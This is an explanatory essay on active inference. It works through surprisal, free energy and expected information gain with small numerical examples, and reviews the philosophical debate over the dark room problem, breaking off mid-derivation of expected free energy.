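# Epistemic value, the dark room problem and niche construction in active inference

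## Surprise, free energy and the choice of experiments: the basic ideas

Active inference is a theory of perception and action. It began in neuroscience, where Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s that the brain works as a statistical model of its surroundings, and researchers have since applied it in philosophy and robotics. On this theory, an agent has a model of how the world produces its observations. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it observes, and it acts to bring about observations that are probable under the model. An observation is surprising if it has a low probability under the model, and the agent tries to keep surprise low.

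Critics object that an agent that minimises surprise ought to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. A related problem arises in practice with an experiment selector, a system that scores possible experiments and proposes or runs the best one. To be useful, it must favour observations it cannot yet predict, which seems at first to be the opposite of avoiding surprise. Both problems can be described with the same few quantities from probability and information theory.

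### A model of a room

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a room is lit or dark, and can only read a cheap light sensor that shows "bright" or "dim". The agent gives lit and dark a probability of 0.5 each. It takes the sensor to show bright with probability 0.9 if the room is lit and 0.2 if the room is dark. These numbers are made up, and the results that follow are plain arithmetic on them in bits, that is, with logarithms to base 2. (Papers in the field often use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

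Together these assumptions form the agent's generative model, its joint probability distribution over hidden states *s* and the observations *o* that they cause:

p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

Here the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to a lit room with a bright reading, 0.05 to lit and dim, 0.10 to dark and bright, and 0.40 to dark and dim. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* that the model is "generative" because an agent can use it to predict its sensations from its beliefs about the world. They add that the hidden states in the model may or may not exist in the outside world.

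Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, so improbable observations score high:

surprisal of o = −log₂ p(o)

A bright reading has probability 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 and a surprisal of 0.86 bits. A dim reading has probability 0.45 and a surprisal of 1.15 bits. Writers on active inference usually shorten "surprisal" to "surprise", but they do not mean the feeling. Da Costa and colleagues warn against reading any conscious experience into the term.

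Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average before looking:

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

For the sensor this comes to 0.99 bits. For the room itself, with its even odds, it is exactly 1 bit.

Once a reading arrives, the posterior is the probability of each hidden state in the light of it, and Bayes' rule supplies the formula:

p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

After a bright reading, the probability that the room is lit rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The result depends a good deal on the starting probability. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects 1% of patients, and a test detects 95% of the sick and clears 85% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive has only a 6% chance of being ill, because the many healthy people produce far more false positives than the few sick people produce true ones.

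One more tool measures how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprisal that come from using distribution *p* when *q* is the right one:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) log₂( q(s) / p(s) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping *q* and *p* generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. From the agent's prior of 0.5 to its posterior of 0.82, the divergence is 0.32 bits.

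### Variational free energy

Computing surprisal requires the probability p(o), which is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. This sum is easy for one lamp and one sensor, but De Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 unknowns, each taking ten possible values, where it has 10⁸⁰ terms. The exact posterior has p(o) in its denominator, so it is also infeasible to compute.

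The way round this is to let the agent hold an approximate belief q(s), which need not be the true posterior, and to work with a quantity that requires only *q* and the generative model. That quantity is variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) log₂( q(s) / p(o, s) )

Its connection with surprisal takes two lines. The joint probability p(o, s) equals p(s | o) p(o). Putting that into the formula and separating the logarithm gives

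F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − log₂ p(o)

The last term is the surprisal, and the divergence before it is never negative. Free energy is therefore at least as large as surprisal, and the two are equal when the belief is the exact posterior. An agent that lowers *F* by improving its belief is doing approximate Bayesian inference, even if it never computes p(o).

Suppose the sensor in the room shows bright and the agent leaves its belief at 0.5. Free energy is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.10), or 1.24 bits, while surprisal is 0.86 bits. The excess is the divergence between the old belief and the posterior, and updating the belief to 0.82 removes it.

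The joint probability also factors the other way, as p(o | s) p(s), and this gives a second reading of the same quantity:

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) log₂ p(o | s)

The divergence here is called complexity, and it measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The sum after the minus sign is accuracy, the average log probability of the observation under the belief. Low free energy needs a belief that accounts for the evidence without moving further than the evidence warrants. The figures for a bright reading show the trade (rounding accounts for a stray 0.01):

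| Belief that the room is lit | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no update) | 0 | −1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.82 (exact posterior) | 0.32 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 1.00 | −0.15 | 1.15 |

Certainty that the room is lit best explains the bright reading, but it does not minimise free energy, because one reading from a fallible sensor does not justify moving a full bit from the prior.

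De Vries thinks calling free energy an "upper bound on surprisal" understates its significance. He treats the divergence from the posterior as a penalty for imperfect inference, so a cruder model with good inference can have lower free energy than a better model with bad inference. This is a sensible way to judge models for a robot with limited time and battery power, though his paper makes a theoretical case and doesn't benchmark the approach against other methods.

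### Changing beliefs and changing observations

If the agent keeps its belief of 0.82 that the room is lit when the sensor reads "dim", free energy rises to 3.09 bits. The agent can lower it to 1.15 bits, the surprisal of "dim", by adopting the posterior, which gives a lit room a probability of only 0.11.

The agent can also keep its belief and switch on the lamp. The sensor then shows bright, and free energy falls to 0.86 bits. All of the improvement comes from accuracy, which rises from −2.78 to −0.55. Complexity stays at 0.32 because it compares the belief with the prior and does not depend on the observation. Inference is "active" when the agent lowers free energy this way, by acting on the world until the observations fit. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, describes the two routes as a symmetry in which perception makes the agent more like the world and action makes the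 world more like the agent.

An agent can change its next observation by switching on a lamp, but also by turning its head or walking into another room, which may leave the rest of the world unchanged. When the agent plans such actions, it doesn't yet have the resulting observations, so it cannot compute *F* for them. Active inference instead ranks the options by a related score, expected free energy.

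In the lamp example, the agent switches on the lamp because it believes the room is lit, so it treats a belief as a goal. This is odd, but active inference does it deliberately. Da Costa and colleagues describe an optimism bias, in which the model gives preferred sensations a higher probability, so that courses of action leading to them become more plausible to the agent. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) gives the example of a person whose body temperature is 35 °C. The reading is "surprising" because it is both unexpected and undesirable, and the person has a motive to get warm. A low probability in such a model can therefore mean either that an event is rare or that this kind of agent avoids it. Much of the argument over dark rooms depends on which meaning a writer intends.

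### The principle and the method

The free energy principle is a mathematical statement about systems that persist. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a thing exists and works out what it must then do, whereas many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist. The paper defines a thing as a set of internal states with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all its interactions with the outside pass. It also assumes that the system as a whole keeps returning to a characteristic range of states. From these assumptions it derives that the internal states, and the part of the boundary that acts on the outside, will change as if to minimise free energy. Ramstead counts rocks, trees and societies among the things to which the principle applies.

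Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics, from which nobody can learn how to throw a ball. They accept that experiments cannot refute the principle, just as they cannot refute a theorem. An experiment can, however, refute a particular generative model proposed for a particular creature. De Vries accepts the derivation but cautions that the dynamics do not force anyone to read a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside. That reading is an interpretation, and for an artificial agent the designer chooses whether to adopt it.

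Active inference here mainly means a scheme for building or modelling agents. Someone specifies a generative model, including the preferences, and a procedure for choosing actions, then runs the result in a simulation or a machine. Murray-Smith and colleagues treat it as a framework for combining probabilistic components that prescribes no particular algorithm, and they point out that it has no direct connection with "active learning", the machine-learning term for choosing which data to label. Da Costa and colleagues use "active inference" for both a principle about living systems and a hypothesis about the brain processes that might carry it out, and they ask readers to keep the two apart. The distinction matters in practice because, if the principle applies even to rocks, it cannot by itself determine whether a given agent will explore or sit still. That depends on the generative model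 and the rule for choosing actions.

### Scoring an experiment

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics about choosing observations. The experimenter writes down a prior p(θ) over the unknown θ and a model p(y | θ, ξ) of the results y that a design ξ might produce. The experimenter then scores the candidate designs before running any of them, and chooses the one with the highest score. An experiment selector automates these steps.

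The usual score goes back to Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who adapted Claude Shannon's measure of information to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians now call it expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it as the entropy of the unknown before the experiment minus the average entropy that will remain afterwards:

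EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | ξ) H(θ | y, ξ)

This is the same number as the mutual information between the result and the unknown, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning the other:

I(θ; y) = Σ p(θ, y) log₂( p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y)) )

It is also the average divergence of the posterior from the prior. For the light sensor, this divergence is 0.32 bits after a bright reading and 0.50 bits after a dim one, so the average weighted by the probabilities of the readings is 0.40 bits.

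A simpler case is a yes-or-no question with even odds and a test that is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. Uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Whatever the test shows, the favoured answer then has probability 0.8, and the entropy of an 80–20 split is 0.722 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A test that is always right would give the full bit. Tossing a coin would give nothing, although its result is as unpredictable as the test's, with an entropy of 1 bit. An unpredictable result therefore adds to the expected information gain only if it depends on the answer.

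The score also depends on what the experimenter already knows. Repeating the 80% test, with independent errors, has an expected gain of only 0.182 bits, because the first result has already removed some of the uncertainty. The medical test from de Vries's example has 95% sensitivity, but its expected gain is 0.023 bits when only one patient in a hundred is ill. The gain is called "expected" because it is an average over possible results, and a single result can increase uncertainty. Here a positive result raises the doctor's entropy from 0.08 to 0.33 bits, and the average gain is positive only because a negative result, which is much more common, nearly rules out the illness.

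*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* treats Lindley's measure as the special case of decision theory in which the utility is information about the unknown. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), it is the value of an experiment to a forecaster under the logarithmic scoring rule. Rainforth and colleagues call it the most commonly used score and typically the best performing, but they also acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation. The formula contains p(y | ξ), which requires the same sort of sum over unknowns that makes surprisal hard to compute, and the selector has to repeat that sum for each result it simulates.

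Their other reservation is that every term in the score comes from the experimenter's own assumptions. They think cruder rules of thumb can work better when no accurate model is available. Suppose the reagent in the 80% test has spoiled, so that its results are now random, but the selector's model has not been updated. The test still scores 0.278 bits, and running it still moves the selector's belief to 0.8, even though the result carries no information.

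## The dark-room argument and the reply from expectations

The dark-room argument has three premises: agents act to minimise surprise; a dark, unchanging room gives less surprise than anywhere else an agent could be; and such rooms are available, since most animals can find a hole or burrow. If all three are true, animals should go into the dark and stay there. But animals forage, play and explore, so at least one premise must be false.

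Critics respond to the dark-room problem by rejecting the claim that agents act only to minimise surprise. Most defenders want to keep this claim because the theory's appeal is that a single principle covers perception, action and everything else a mind does, so they deny that the dark room is the least surprising place.

### From a question about models to an empty room

Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, raised the underlying difficulty without mentioning a dark room. In *Some Puzzles Relating to the Free-Energy Principle* (2010), he asked what determines the range of causes that an agent's generative model can represent, and found no principle in Friston's theory that settles it. He thought the suggestion that agents come to match their surroundings was circular, because they can form a matching internal structure only if they already have one. He also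 doubted that free energy added anything, since minimising surprise seemed to provide the whole explanation.

Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, replied that the form of the model and its priors fix the range of causes, and that natural selection can count as a process that improves models over evolutionary time. He answered the charge of redundancy by arguing that an agent cannot calculate its surprise but can calculate its free energy. This second answer is good, but the answer about priors only replaces the original question with the question of where the priors come from.

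The empty room appears in Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a dialogue in which Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Andy Clark as a philosopher. Thornton imagines going to a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. He might decide he is at an athletics meeting. But his surprise depends on the interpretation he brings to the scene, so surprise cannot explain how he came to have that interpretation.

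Thornton then offers a choice between two readings of the theory. In the first, agents have no substantial interpretation of the world and the probabilities are the frequencies of raw sensory data, so the best way to reduce surprise is to block out the senses or find the nearest dark room. In the second, agents may have any interpretation at all, so the dark room is no longer a problem, but only because the theory has become true by definition.

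Later critics mostly target predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's main task is to minimise errors in its predictions. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the dark room is a serious problem for any theory that tries to explain motivation by prediction alone. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, presented the argument to psychologists and started an exchange of letters with the theory's defenders. Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference*, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who repeats the argument in his most recent book and concludes that perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing surprise.

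### Why a dark room can be surprising

In the 2012 dialogue, Friston rejects the second premise by separating two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations, or how much they vary. (Here *s* stands for sensations, the observations *o* of a generative model, not hidden states.) H(s | m) is the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with model *m*. Darkness reduces H(s) to zero. But according to Friston, agents minimise H(s | m), which can be high in the dark if the model gives darkness a low probability. He compares this to arriving for a football match and finding the ground empty, which surprises the visitor even though very little is happening.

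Let r(s) be how often a room produces each sensation, and m(s) the probability that the agent's model gives it. The average surprise then splits into two parts:

−Σ r(s) log₂ m(s) = H(r) + KL( r ‖ m )

The entropy H(r) measures the room's variability, and the divergence measures the mismatch between the model and the room. Turning off the lights removes the variability but may leave a very large mismatch.

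An example with two imaginary rooms shows the sizes involved. The dark room always yields "dark", and the lit room yields faces or objects equally often. One agent's model gives dark a probability of 0.02 and faces and objects 0.49 each. A second agent has learned to expect darkness, and its model gives dark 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The values in the table are calculated from these invented probabilities, in bits per observation.

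| Room | Entropy of the sensations | Average surprise if the agent expects light | Average surprise if the agent expects darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 5.64 | 0.03 |
| Lit | 1.00 | 1.03 | 6.64 |

The agent that expects light leaves the dark room, where its surprise is 5.64 bits, all of it from the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. In the lit room it still has 1.03 bits of surprise, nearly all because it can't predict whether a face or an object will come next. The agent that expects darkness stays in the dark room.

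Friston accepts the second agent, noting that cave-dwelling animals exist and have evolved to predict and move about in caves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about bats. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) call the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". They write that most agents would find it highly surprising to be shut in a dark room and starving, however steady the sensory input.

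This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because the room with lower entropy can have higher surprise. But the result depends on the figure of 0.02. In this example, an agent that treats faces and objects alike leaves the dark if it gives darkness a probability below one third and stays if the probability is higher. At exactly one third, both rooms cost 1.58 bits and the agent has no preference. The reply therefore needs an explanation of why the probability of darkness is low and what keeps it low.

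### Three problems under one name

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) thinks the dark-room problem is a cluster of concerns. His negative problem is the suspicion that minimising surprise means minimising stimulation, which Friston's distinction between H(s) and H(s | m) resolves. The positive problem is whether an agent that only minimises surprise would ever play, explore or take advantage of a windfall. The triviality problem is whether the theory still has any empirical content if its defenders can appeal to whatever expectations they need.

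Each answer tends to raise another difficulty. A defender who gives the agent a model of its natural surroundings must explain how that model leads to play. The obvious answer is that evolution supplied expectations that produce play, but a critic can respond that evolution could have supplied expectations that produce any behavior.

Sims also considers avoiding all three problems by letting something other than surprise drive some actions. An animal might learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, without modelling why, and so leave the dark room to get food. Sims expects few defenders to welcome this, because it abandons the unified account of perception and action. In the versions that Clark and others have worked out, a higher-level model determines when such habits take over, and Sims argues that surprise minimisation then governs everything again.

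### Expectations that experience must not change

If its model learns, an agent that expects light can come to expect darkness. Suppose the agent starts with beliefs that carry the weight of 100 observations, 2 of darkness, 49 of faces and 49 of objects. It adds each new observation to the tally and uses the proportions as its probabilities. If it is then locked in the dark room, after 47 more observations the tally is 49 of each, so all three are equally probable. After one more, the dark room is less surprising than the lit one, and the agent will stay even if the door opens.

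After 4,800 dark observations, the proportions are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same as for the agent that always expected darkness. At one observation a second, this change takes 80 minutes. People do not respond this way. Sun and Firestone suppose that people would find several hours in such a room dreadfully boring and days or weeks unbearable.

Friston's reply works only if some expectations do not respond to experience in the ordinary way. Schwartenbeck and colleagues give their agent "goal priors" over the states it will end up in, and these stay the same whatever it senses. Sims asks what could keep such priors fixed. If the brain merely represents them, as it represents the layout of a room, there seems to be no reason why prediction errors should not revise them too.

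Sims suggests that some of these expectations are part of the body. His example is cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. An internal clock of about 24 hours keeps them apart, and it keeps running without light to set it. If photosynthesis happens at the wrong time, phosphate builds up and resets the clock. Sims treats the rhythm as a prior and the phosphate as an error signal. The case shows that a physical process can keep to a pattern and still be corrected. It is much less clear whether a chemical cycle in a bacterium is an "expectation" in any sense that explains human motivation.

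In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, Klein argues that hunger would not drive the agent out of the dark room, because it is easy to predict there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." A correct forecast of starvation produces no prediction error. Sims would say that the body expects to be well fed, so every hunger signal is an error however well the brain foresees it. Both can be right, because Klein uses "expect" for a forecast of hunger signals, while Sims uses it for a level that the body acts to maintain.

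Sun and Firestone see the same difficulty in the case of a thirsty person. According to predictive processing, she predicts that she is drinking, registers that she isn't, and removes the error by drinking. She could also remove it by predicting that she will not drink, which is often easier than finding water. A defender might rule that out by making the prediction "I drink when I am thirsty" immune to evidence. But people go without water when they learn that it is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike.

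*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, sets out Klein's later and more general version of this point. A prediction that drives action must resist revision, or the agent will revise it instead of acting. But the agent must also revise that prediction when it learns that the action is no longer worth taking. One could add exceptions to the rule, such as "unless the water is contaminated", but the list would be endless, and the animal would have to be born with most of it.

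The locked-up agent has a small version of this problem. If its opinion has the weight of a million observations instead of 100, it needs 470,000 dark observations before the two rooms come out equal. This keeps one bad night in a cellar from changing the agent's mind, but it also makes the agent very slow to change its mind when it has a good reason to.

### Four robots and a deliberate tautology

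If what counts as surprising depends on an agent's expectations, a critic can ask what determines those expectations. Thornton raises this question in the dialogue, using the example of four imaginary camera robots that are supposed to film a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. Each then sees a pink blob in the top right corner of its picture.

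The robot MIN1 derives its probabilities from the way light falls on solid objects. Under its model, a pink blob is possible but not very likely in a stadium, so it moves about to get a sharper view of the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. MIN2 uses the statistics of the image, under which blobs are normal, and does nothing. MIN3 uses the texture of neighbouring pixels. Its model makes a plain pink patch improbable, so it wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which fits the model very well. MIN4's model includes football, social conventions and the behaviour of solid objects. It recognises a pink elephant in the middle of the pitch and flees.

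The behaviour of Thornton's robot MIN3 is in effect another version of the dark room, and Thornton could have invented more such robots. "Reduce surprise" is compatible with crashing, sitting still, staring at a flag and running away, so by itself it predicts none of them.

Clark replies that the choice of model is less free than Thornton suggests. If the robots have to survive and reproduce, those with unsuitable ways of measuring surprise will disappear. Friston agrees and adds that in any given environment only one model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer will select it. Clark objects that someone has to specify the robot's job and the period over which to average, and he cannot see that the theory supplies either. He also doubts that a wood, which supports many kinds of animal, has one optimal inhabitant. Friston answers that one could in principle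 rank woodland creatures by their average surprise.

If selection depended only on the surprise of what agents observe in the two rooms, that ranking would favour the agent in the dark, and the dark-room argument would return at the level of evolution. No model of the lit room can average less than 1 bit, because faces and objects are equally likely there, while the agent that expects darkness averages 0.03 bits in its own room. To avoid this result, Friston has to include the sensations of a starving body and count them as surprising. They are surprising to living animals because creatures that were content to starve left no descendants, so average surprise reflects the result of natural selection and doesn't explain it.

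Friston comes close to conceding this. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and adds that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to the circularity in natural selection, where an animal exists because it is fit and counts as fit because it exists. He later agrees it is a truism that agents in unsurprising states are often in those states, but says that the bound free energy places on surprise explains how creatures bring this about and why they must perform some kind of perceptual inference. This is a substantive claim about perception, but it gives no reason to expect one of the four robots over another.

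Some philosophers see no great harm in the tautology. Sims reports Jakob Hohwy as arguing that a good scientific explanation need not be falsifiable, and that natural selection also seems partly true by definition, although almost everyone regards it as an empirical theory. Klein, whom Sims quotes, objects that a tautology can at best give a reason to believe that something is so, and cannot explain why it happens. The comparison with natural selection does not fully answer this objection. A biologist explains why a cave fish is blind by appealing to darkness, the energy needed to grow eyes and the inheritance of small differences. All of these could have been otherwise, and the definition of fitness adds nothing to the explanation.

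Klein (2018) argues that defenders face a dilemma. If they propose an actual predictive architecture for the brain to solve the dark-room problem, it is either empirically inadequate or too demanding to compute. If they rely only on the free energy principle, they may escape the problem, but only because the principle is a highly idealised model and so literally false of the world. The computing difficulty is clearest when an agent has to choose between several actions. Junker and colleagues explain that an agent with a measure of value can compare the actions directly, while an agent with only predictions has to specify each one through long chains of conditions.

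Klein draws the hopeful conclusion that real creatures may have various forms of motivation, some of them in the body, that are all consistent with the idealised principle. This fits Sims's bacterial clock, but it also means that we cannot tell from the principle which form a creature has. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished note on the same dispute, Klein (2020) states this as a general rule for brain science, that capturing a phenomenon exactly in mathematics does not show that one has found the mechanism behind it.

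Sun and Firestone see a precedent in behaviourism. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour. Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves or imitating the sounds of cars, and Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to "self-prediction". If people leave dark rooms because they predict they will not stay there, then we can also say that they dance because they predict they will not stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

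The precedent is more a warning than a refutation. An appeal to self-prediction explains nothing when the only evidence for the prediction is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Body temperature and blood sugar offer independent evidence, because physiologists can measure the level the body defends and find the organs that defend it. So far, there is no comparable evidence for a prediction of dancing.

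### Controlled optimism

Two groups of defenders answered Sun and Firestone in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defended the reply from expectations in *Controlled Optimism*. Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave a separate reply in *Curious Inferences*, based on the value of information over longer periods.

They argue that an agent needs its optimism bias. An animal in a famine keeps expecting adequate glucose, and the persistent error makes it forage. Many of these expectations are deep-set and innate, but people also acquire more flexible ones. The letter cites placebo studies in which confident expectation of relief affected responses as far down as the spinal cord. Experimenters in these studies changed the effect by changing how confident the subjects were. They use the word "controlled" because an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence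 in its expectations.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer the question about thirst by appealing to precision, the confidence that an agent attaches to a prediction or an error signal. Precise predictions about the body's own movements are especially able to cause those movements. An agent also has expectations about when to act and when to change its mind. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than the signals from the stomach. When a child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics finds that she isn't, she lets what was a goal become an ordinary belief about herself. Whether a state works as a belief or a goal is, in their words, "a constant negotiation".

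This explains how a prediction could hold firm in one situation and give way in another, which Klein had said was impossible without an endless list of exceptions. But the explanation is only as good as the independent evidence about precision. In the placebo studies, the experimenters set the subjects' confidence and then observed what followed. Nobody measured precision in the hunger striker's case, and the only evidence that the ideological expectation had the higher precision is that the striker refuses food.

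Van de Cruys and colleagues maintain that their theory is highly testable. Once someone has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. They add that the rival account, in which beliefs and desires combine to produce actions, is hard to falsify. They have a point about the circularity of ordinary explanations such as "she gave to charity because she wanted to be charitable". But to test their own theory, an investigator has to specify the initial expectations before seeing the behaviour, and the letter gives no procedure for doing so.

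In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) respond by adding to the dark room an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They call the result the Homeostatic Room. An agent with expectations only about its bodily state should be content there, yet a person seems unlikely to stay. Defenders can extend the optimism to friends and country walks, but Sun and Firestone argue that this brings desires back in, because to be optimistic is roughly to predict that what one wants will happen. A hermit's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's might be a feast with friends. Identifying optimistic predictions therefore requires knowing what the person wants, but predictive processing was meant to do without desires.

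They add that defining optimism by what was good for our ancestors does not help either, because the hermit's way of life is not an evolutionary drive. This part of their case is weaker than the rest, because a defender may say that "optimistic" is only a label observers use and that the agent itself contains only predictions with various degrees of precision.

Their other argument, which does not depend on the label, is that people often make predictions they hope will turn out false. Someone going out for the evening predicts from experience that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If people acted to make their predictions come true, she should drink more, and her friends, who now predict the same thing, should encourage her. Similarly, an investor who expects a crash does not try to cause one, and a voter who expects her candidate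 to lose does not campaign for the opponent.

Sun and Firestone consider two possible replies. The first is that the drinker's real predictions differ from the ones she reports, but people would then have to be extraordinarily ignorant of their own minds. The second is that she predicts she will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it. Such a prediction is hard to constrain, because a theorist can always add another alternative afterwards, and it does not obviously fit the investor or the voter, who may do nothing.

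### Forecasts and goals

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drinker's honest forecast gives a probability of 0.8 to drinking too much and 0.2 to stopping in time. Drinking too much is then the less surprising outcome, at 0.32 bits against 2.32, so an agent that acted to minimise surprise under this distribution would order another drink. Now suppose a second distribution expresses her goal, with 0.05 on drinking too much and 0.95 on stopping. Drinking too much now has a surprise of 4.32 bits and stopping has 0.07, so the same agent would stop. No single distribution could serve her as both an accurate forecast and a sensible goal.

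The same split occurs with good fortune. Sims repeats an example from Gershman and Daw in which a person who has been poor all her life is handed a winning lottery ticket. Wealth is very improbable given her experience, but she should still take the ticket. In the theory's defence, Sims suggests that a deeper expectation of having enough to eat outweighs the shallower expectation of poverty. That may be so, but he also observes that the deeper such expectations lie, the more they seem to describe what is valuable rather than what is probable.

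Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, whereas a person with an unmet desire has a reason to change the world. In ordinary English, "expect" covers both. A weather forecaster expects rain and a teacher expects pupils to arrive on time, but the teacher does not simply revise the estimate when half the class is late. Friston's reply to the dark-room argument, that humans do not expect to live in dark rooms, works if he means "expect" as the teacher does. If he means it as the forecaster does, an hour and twenty minutes in the dark could be enough to make the agent revise its expectation and stay.

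The textbook on active inference by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston states that a good fit between model and world has a descriptive side, because the model accounts for the creature's sensations, and a prescriptive side, because the creature brings about the sensations it prefers. Lundh quotes this passage and takes it as a recognition that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. He believes that the dark-room objection fails, since surprise is always relative to a model and human models include a preference for light. But he doubts that a creature as simple as a bacterium could have the optimism bias that the textbook ascribes to it.

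Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two different theories under one name. In the "optimistic" version, the agent has only predictions, some of which are favourable and resist revision, and it acts to make them come true. In the "preference" version, the agent estimates its current state and, separately, scores possible courses of action against the outcomes it prefers. It can believe it is in one state while preferring another, which is what Hume's followers mean by having a belief and a desire. Junker and colleagues date the preference version to models that Friston and others published in 2015.

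Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already taken the essential step in 2013. They score a course of action by the divergence between its likely outcomes and the outcomes the agent desires. They still call the distribution over desired outcomes a belief about where the agent will end up, but it works as a goal, because it is used to rank actions and never changes in response to evidence.

The agent locked in the dark room poses no problem if its forecasts and preferences are separate distributions. After 4,800 observations, it correctly forecasts darkness in that room with near certainty, but its preferences still assign a probability of 0.02 to darkness and 0.49 each to faces and objects. When the door opens, the outcomes of staying diverge from its preferences by 5.64 bits and those of leaving by 0.03 bits, so it leaves.

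Junker and colleagues conclude that defenders must choose between parsimony and scope. A theory that contains only predictions fails to explain much of what people do. Adding something that plays the role of desire lets the theory explain more, but makes it resemble older ones, such as Bayesian decision theory and reinforcement learning, that represent probabilities and values separately. This matters little to people who build artificial agents, since they have to specify the agent's preferences anyway, but it is a serious problem for those who hoped to show that desires are really predictions.

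Preferences like these determine only where the agent ends up. Suppose the agent is in the lit room and can enter a third room that it has never seen, where it expects the same mixture of faces and objects. The two rooms score the same, so its preferences give it no reason to go and look.

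## The information-seeking term in expected free energy

Active inference can give the agent a reason to look into the unseen room, because the agent compares policies by their expected free energy, which includes the information each policy should bring. The agent favours policies with low expected free energy. The part of this score that rewards information is epistemic value, and the part that rewards preferred observations is pragmatic value. Both are in bits, so the agent can trade one for the other.

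### The definition

Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, defines the expected free energy of a policy π at one future time step, which in bits is

G(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) [ log₂ q(s | π) − log₂ p̃(o, s) ]

- *s* and *o* are the hidden state and the observation at that future time. The sum runs over every combination of the two.
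- q(s | π) is the probability that the agent gives to each state if it follows the policy.
- q(o, s | π) is the agent's joint forecast of states and observations. It equals p(o | s) q(s | π), where p(o | s) comes from the generative model.
- p̃(o, s) is a version of the model biased towards what the agent prefers. It equals p̃(o) q(s | o, π), where p̃(o) is the distribution that encodes preferences and q(s | o, π) is the belief the agent would hold after observing *o*.

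For a policy with several steps, the agent adds up the scores for each step.

The expression in brackets resembles variational free energy, which also compares a belief about states with a joint distribution over states and observations. But the agent has not made these observations yet, so it averages over everything it might observe. The preferences p̃(o) also replace the agent's forecast of its observations. *EcoNet* (2025), which describes a system for planning household energy use, makes this replacement explicit by writing the preferences as p(o | C). Researchers disagree about whether the replacement follows from minimising free energy.

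*Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) uses G to set the agent's prior belief about which policy it will follow. In the simplest version, the probability of a policy is proportional to 2 to the power −G, so a policy whose G is one bit lower than another's is twice as probable. Many simulations also multiply G by a precision factor, which controls how consistently the agent chooses the best policy.

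### Two ways of dividing the score

To get the first form, replace p̃(o, s) in the definition with p̃(o) q(s | o, π) and separate the logarithm. The bracket becomes

log₂ q(s | π) − log₂ q(s | o, π) − log₂ p̃(o)

The first two terms compare the agent's belief before the observation with its belief afterwards. Their average is minus the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is minus the mutual information between state and observation. Therefore

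G(π) = − I(s; o | π) − Σ q(o | π) log₂ p̃(o)

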